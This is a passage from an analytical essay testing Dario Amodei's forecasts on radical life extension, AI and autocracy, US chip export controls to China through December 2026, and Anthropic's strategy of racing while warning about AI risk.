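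Even three years per decade is now too optimistic. In October 2024, a few days before Amodei's essay came out, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published a study in *Nature Aging* of death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Olshansky, who teaches public health in Chicago, has long argued that lifespans have a natural ceiling. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that progress slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. In the last decade of the data, life expectancy rose at a rate of less than two years per decade in eight of the ten populations. Even in Hong Kong, Olshansky's team expects only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

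They also calculated that if Japanese women's life expectancy rose at the old pace of 0.3 years annually for another 75 years, it would reach 110, and 6% of the women would live to 150. Olshansky told Scientific American that he and his colleagues had avoided the word "ridiculous" but hoped readers would think of it themselves. Amodei's scenario is far more extreme because the average lifespan would be 150.

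Gains in lifespan also get harder because an adult's odds of dying double about every eight years of age, a regularity known as the Gompertz law, which Works in Progress' *The perks of being a mole rat* describes. Eighty extra years contain ten doublings, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so for a 160-year-old to have the same risk of dying as an 80-year-old today, death rates would have to fall roughly a thousandfold at every age. Curing cancer would not come close to achieving that. By the same rule, each extra year of life requires cutting death rates by about 8%. Olshansky's team calculated 9.5% for Japanese men and 20.3% for Japanese women, so if anything the rule understates the cut needed.

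Slower aging could extend lives this far without a thousandfold reduction in the risk of dying from disease. If the odds of dying doubled every 16 years instead of every 8, people would not face the risk of today's 80-year-olds until somewhere between 140 and 160, depending on how early in life the slowing began. *Extending maximal human lifespan*, a chapter from Israel's Weizmann Institute, reaches a similar conclusion with a model of aging as damage that builds up faster than the body clears it. In that model, extending the maximum requires slowing the build-up or speeding up the clearing.

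Olshansky's study is therefore strong evidence about the trend in life expectancy but almost none about whether a breakthrough is possible. He and his colleagues called radical life extension implausible unless new technologies address aging itself, and they acknowledged that they could not predict such advances. The biologist William Mair, interviewed for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), also described the study as backward-looking, and noted that maximum lifespan had not changed while the average rose. Another century of ordinary biological research might still have doubled the lifespan, but the last century is poor evidence that it would have.

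### Treatments for aging itself

Amodei's argument from other animals is better. Some turtles live 200 years, and he cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by up to half. Silencing a single gene can nearly double the life of a worm, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, and naked mole rats may be the one mammal whose odds of dying don't rise with age. Biology evidently allows very different rates of aging. But these examples don't show how to slow aging in a person who is already 50, and interventions tend to have smaller effects in animals closer to us than worms. Rapamycin, one of the best-tested drugs, lengthened the lives of the longest-lived mice by 9% to 14%.

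The more ambitious approach is cellular reprogramming, which partly returns adult cells to a younger state. *Is biological age reversible?* describes a team that rejuvenated aged kidneys outside the body and transplanted them into rats. Treating a whole person is much harder. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a specialist in cancer cells, doubts that anyone could hold back aging this way without serious side effects.

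Even if a treatment worked, proving that it lengthened human life would take a long time. Amodei hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurements such as blood tests that would show within months whether a drug slows aging. But researchers can only be sure that a biomarker predicts long life once they have seen how long people live, so the first proof would take decades. *Beyond the hallmarks of aging* (2025) adds that animals often die of a few particular diseases, so a drug can lengthen their lives by delaying those diseases without slowing aging in general. A biomarker could mislead researchers in the same way if it improved because a drug delayed particular diseases.

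Some enthusiasts reply that the first treatment doesn't have to let people live to 150. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey set out the idea that if medicine adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy each year, people can keep living until the next improvement arrives. Amodei's essay also uses this idea. In FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz discusses a 50-year gain in lifespan within the next ten years. But escape velocity requires a first treatment that slows human aging, followed quickly by better ones.

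The field was still far from that in 2026. In February, David Wood, a director of a foundation devoted to escape velocity, was asking for money to test combinations of treatments on middle-aged mice, as he explains in *Removing the pressure to rush*.

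## Autocracy, chip export controls and Anthropic's strategy

Late in Thursday's panel, the moderator noted that Amodei's otherwise optimistic essay expresses doubt about whether AI will help democracy more than dictatorship. Amodei called this one of his deepest worries. In science and medicine "the wind is at our back", he said, but on this he was "not sure it's gonna go right", according to Digital Watch's transcript.

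### Dictators and the people they need

Dictators have always needed informers and clerks to watch the population, and soldiers willing to shoot protesters. Amodei fears that AI could do this work instead. He asked the panel to imagine China controlling ten million virtual minds, each smarter than any Nobel Prize winner. They could run a surveillance state, analyze intelligence and steer fleets of drones. The day before, he had told Bloomberg that he was "very worried about 1984 scenarios, or worse", a reference to George Orwell's novel about a totalitarian state.

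The moderator asked whether dictatorships would get more out of AI than democracies, or whether AI itself tends to produce dictatorship. Amodei worried about both, and wondered whether AI is "stabilizing to autocracies and destabilizing to democracies". His argument supports the first half much better than the second. A ruler who needs fewer helpers has fewer people who can refuse an order or join a coup. Amodei didn't explain how AI would destabilize a democracy, but his premise suggests one way. An elected leader who wants to stay in office illegally also needs police and officials to cooperate, and AI could remove that obstacle too. Chip controls wouldn't help in that case, because the country would have all the chips it wanted.

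Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, asked Amodei in February 2025 whether freely downloadable AI might help citizens against their rulers. Amodei doubted it. He compared having a model on a flash drive to having a copy of TikTok's code, which wouldn't change TikTok's effect on society. He thought the ability to run AI at scale mattered more, and that in an autocracy the state has that ability.

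Amodei's remedies were all for democracies. He said AI could improve public services, so that citizens see their government doing something for them. It could also summarize positions in a debate and help people find common ground, which Anthropic had tried with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on collective decision-making. It might help courts treat similar cases alike, though he urged care there. Mark Rutte, speaking last, gave a reason to expect little from these remedies. He thought voters were leaving the centrist parties because those parties had no answers on migration or on climate policy that keeps economies competitive, which he said had "nothing to do with AI". Better services are still worth having, but autocracies can provide them too.

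When Amodei spoke about money, he was also worried about power inside democracies. At the TIME dinner he feared that the concentration of wealth could rise fivefold or tenfold "without intervention", which would take a fortune like Rockefeller's to between 7.5% and 15% of a year's national output. He called job displacement perhaps the most important question. He expected people to adapt in the near term by learning skills that complement AI, but he told the Journal that once AI is better at almost everything, society will have to discuss how to organize the economy. He didn't say at either event what intervention he had in mind.

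### How chip controls are meant to buy time

Amodei's proposal for the international side of the problem was much more definite. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. He illustrated why chips matter so much in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published a few days after Davos. If a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%. A developer with a tenth of the chips would then solve 20 percentage points fewer of those tasks.

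Amodei expected AI that outperforms almost all humans to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could get that many chips, the US and China would each have what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and China might put more of its AI to military use. If it couldn't, only the US and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they could perhaps use it to build better AI and make their lead last. He didn't want to deny China the medical or economic benefits. He told ChinaTalk that American companies could rent Chinese customers time on a model for designing cancer drugs and block questions about hydrogen bombs.

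The lead is also supposed to make AI safer. Amodei told Schneider that if the US is two years ahead, it can perhaps spend six months making sure its models are safe and still be 18 months ahead. In the Journal interview, he had said that if the two countries are level and "we slow down 3 months to mitigate the risks of our own models", China gets there first, as The Decoder quotes him. He called the controls "absolutely existential" for this reason.

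His figures allow a rough estimate of how large an advantage in chips this takes. He guesses that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold each year. A rival whose stock of chips is R times smaller than the leader's, and stays that size, could then match the leader's present model after

years = log R / log 4

If a rival learns better methods as quickly as the leader, a threefold shortage of chips puts it nine or ten months behind, a tenfold shortage about 20 months, and a sixteenfold shortage two years. It catches up sooner if it buys more chips in the meantime. Amodei thought a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible, and even two years would require stopping Chinese spies from stealing the models, which he called "quite challenging".

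### DeepSeek, Huawei and the allies

In the week of Davos, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's first one. Reports that R1's base model, V3, had cost only $6 million to train helped knock 17% off Nvidia's share price, and many people concluded that the chip export controls were useless.

Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly what people should have expected. Costs were falling fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse than the leading American models of a year earlier, so a cost eight times lower than theirs would be normal. The $6 million also covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which he put within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had. By the formula above, a shortage of that size corresponds to a lag of six to ten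 months. Amodei estimated that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older.

DeepSeek had still relied on Nvidia's Hopper chips. Some were probably H100s, which the US had never allowed into China and which must have been smuggled in. Others were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which the US banned in October 2023. The rest were H20s, a weaker chip that was still legal and that Amodei wanted banned. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion, and that the controls were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips, not tens of thousands.

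Amodei's argument is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek proved the controls useless, but it doesn't show that they work, since by his own account DeepSeek didn't have far fewer chips than its American rivals. The controls would only be tested when training a leading model took more chips than anyone could smuggle.

Nvidia objects that every chip it can't sell in China is a sale for Huawei, which then has more money and customers to help it improve its own chips. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. He didn't think this mattered, because he expected the contest over AI to come in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and because the US also restricts the machines China would need to make better chips.

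That reply depends on his timeline, which has moved later. In September 2026 he wrote that his proposals would widen America's lead "over the next 3-5 years", the period when AI matters most geopolitically, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The decisive period would now end between 2029 and 2031. If it keeps moving later, it will eventually reach the years when he expects Huawei to have caught up.

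Ruth Porat of Google raised a different problem on the panel. She said heads of state tell her they want American technology but will go digital with another supplier if the Americans aren't there. She brought up the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued that month to limit how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Amodei supported the rule because it made it harder for Chinese companies to get chips through front companies abroad. He also had an answer to Porat's concern. In an article, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, had pointed out that there was no noteworthy cluster of Huawei's AI chips outside China. Other countries therefore had no other supplier for chips of this kind in early 2025. But Porat was talking about long-term relationships, and a country that feels rationed has a reason to welcome Huawei once Huawei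 has chips to spare.

### The rules from January 2025 to December 2026

The diffusion rule never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The administration had begun requiring a license for the H20 in April, which stopped sales to China, but in July it agreed to grant the licenses.

The bigger change concerned the H200, a much stronger chip. On 8 December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The US government would take 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set out the new rule in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials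 had previously presumed they would refuse licenses for such chips, but from 15 January 2026 they were to judge each application on its merits. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, exports must not delay American orders, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers.

Even under that last limit, for every million H200s sold in the US, up to 500,000 could go to China, ten times the stock of chips that DeepSeek reportedly had a year earlier. Sales on that scale would bring China much closer to the millions of chips that Amodei wanted to keep from it.

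Five days later he was back in Davos, where he told Bloomberg's editor-in-chief that the decision was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). The comparison is overdone, because most chips are used for ordinary work and a chip becomes a weapon only if somebody makes it one. His better argument was that the heads of Chinese AI companies say the embargo is what holds them back (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision*, 2026).

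Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that selling the H200 under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Nvidia's argument. But Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that the White House adviser David Sacks had already said China was "rejecting" the chip. If Sacks was right, the sales would do less harm than Amodei feared, but they would also do less to keep China dependent on Nvidia. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

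The government tightened controls on indirect routes while loosening them on direct sales. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a license to supply these chips to Chinese-owned companies, even outside China, but it let data centers keep using chips they already had. A Chinese company that was not allowed to buy a chip could still get around the rules more simply by renting time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. In February 2025, Amodei had been fairly relaxed about renting because the US can cut off access at once, though he wanted it stopped before AI became too powerful.

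In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against such remote access, which also formally ended the diffusion rule. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), companies now need licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Sellers with deals under way have 90 days to get the licenses. So as of December, a Chinese company may be able to buy an H200 openly but will find it harder to rent a better chip in Malaysia.

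### How far behind China is

On the panel, Porat said the American lead in models was "at least a year" and narrowing. A few days later, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said China was just months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and that ranked above most American models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips* (2026).

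These are informed guesses and one ranking, and none of them suggests a lead close to two years. If the lead were eight months, the six months of safety work in Amodei's example would reduce it to two months.

Model comparisons show much less about whether the export controls work, because nobody knows how close China would be without them. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A lab that does this can stay close behind the leader with few chips, but would find it hard to overtake. Companies also compare only the models they have released, and the comparisons leave out how many copies each country can run. A "country of geniuses" needs chips to run as well as to train, so two nations with equally good models could have very different numbers of geniuses.

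### Building what he warns about

Even a long American lead would not by itself give Anthropic time for safety work, because its nearest rivals are also American. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, OpenAI would pass it long before any Chinese company did. Amodei answered in February 2025 that the government can bind all American companies with one law, which it can't do to China. Until there is such a law, a company that behaves well makes the others look bad and gives regulators a reason to go after them. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had also held back its first version of Claude for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race.

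At Davos in January 2025, Amodei doubted the funding of OpenAI's Stargate and said it was "hard to make head or tail" of the plan. Elon Musk wrote that the partners "don't actually have the money", which OpenAI's Sam Altman denied. Less than two years later, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments of its own, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

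Amodei was asking whether Stargate's backers had really promised the money, whereas Anthropic has promised its money but still has to earn or raise it. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of sales. Growth could shorten that a great deal, but it depends on customers preferring Anthropic's models to OpenAI's. Stopping for six months would be very expensive for a company in this position.

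Anthropic had by then dropped its own promise to pause. Until February 2026, its safety policy included commitments to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. The obvious argument for dropping them is Amodei's catch-22 from Davos, with American rivals in the place of China: a careful company that pauses alone loses its position and doesn't stop anyone else. That argument is reasonable, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. Dropping the promise also weakens the idea of leading by example, since rivals can now point to Anthropic when they decline to promise anything.

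The remaining option is for companies and countries to act together. In 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that AI companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Companies do face a legal risk. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Amodei also wrote that month that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that this contradicts Amodei's demand to hold China back. Amodei had in effect already answered this objection when he told ChinaTalk that the US should negotiate from strength, but China has little reason to trust a partner whose stated aim is to stay ahead.

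Xiang also attributed Amodei's views on China to commercial interest. Nvidia had similarly accused him in 2025 of "lobbying for regulatory capture", or seeking rules that favor his own company. Anthropic responded that it still supported "strong and balanced export controls", Fortune (2025) reported. Controls do hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) points out, and a chief executive who thought only of money would be unlikely to compare his investor's exports to selling nuclear weapons.

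The US government, which would have to pass the law and grant the waiver, has itself been in a dispute with Anthropic. In June 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department put export controls on the company's newest models. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to concerns about the release.

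On 18 November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the pause commitments that Anthropic had dropped. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to be developed faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

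Amodei could accept most of that description and still defend the strategy, because he has always argued that others will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. That defense depends on Anthropic making the others more careful rather than mainly making them hurry. Its early delay in releasing Claude is evidence that it makes them more careful. But it has since released some of the strongest models in the world, and each has given OpenAI and Google a reason to go faster.
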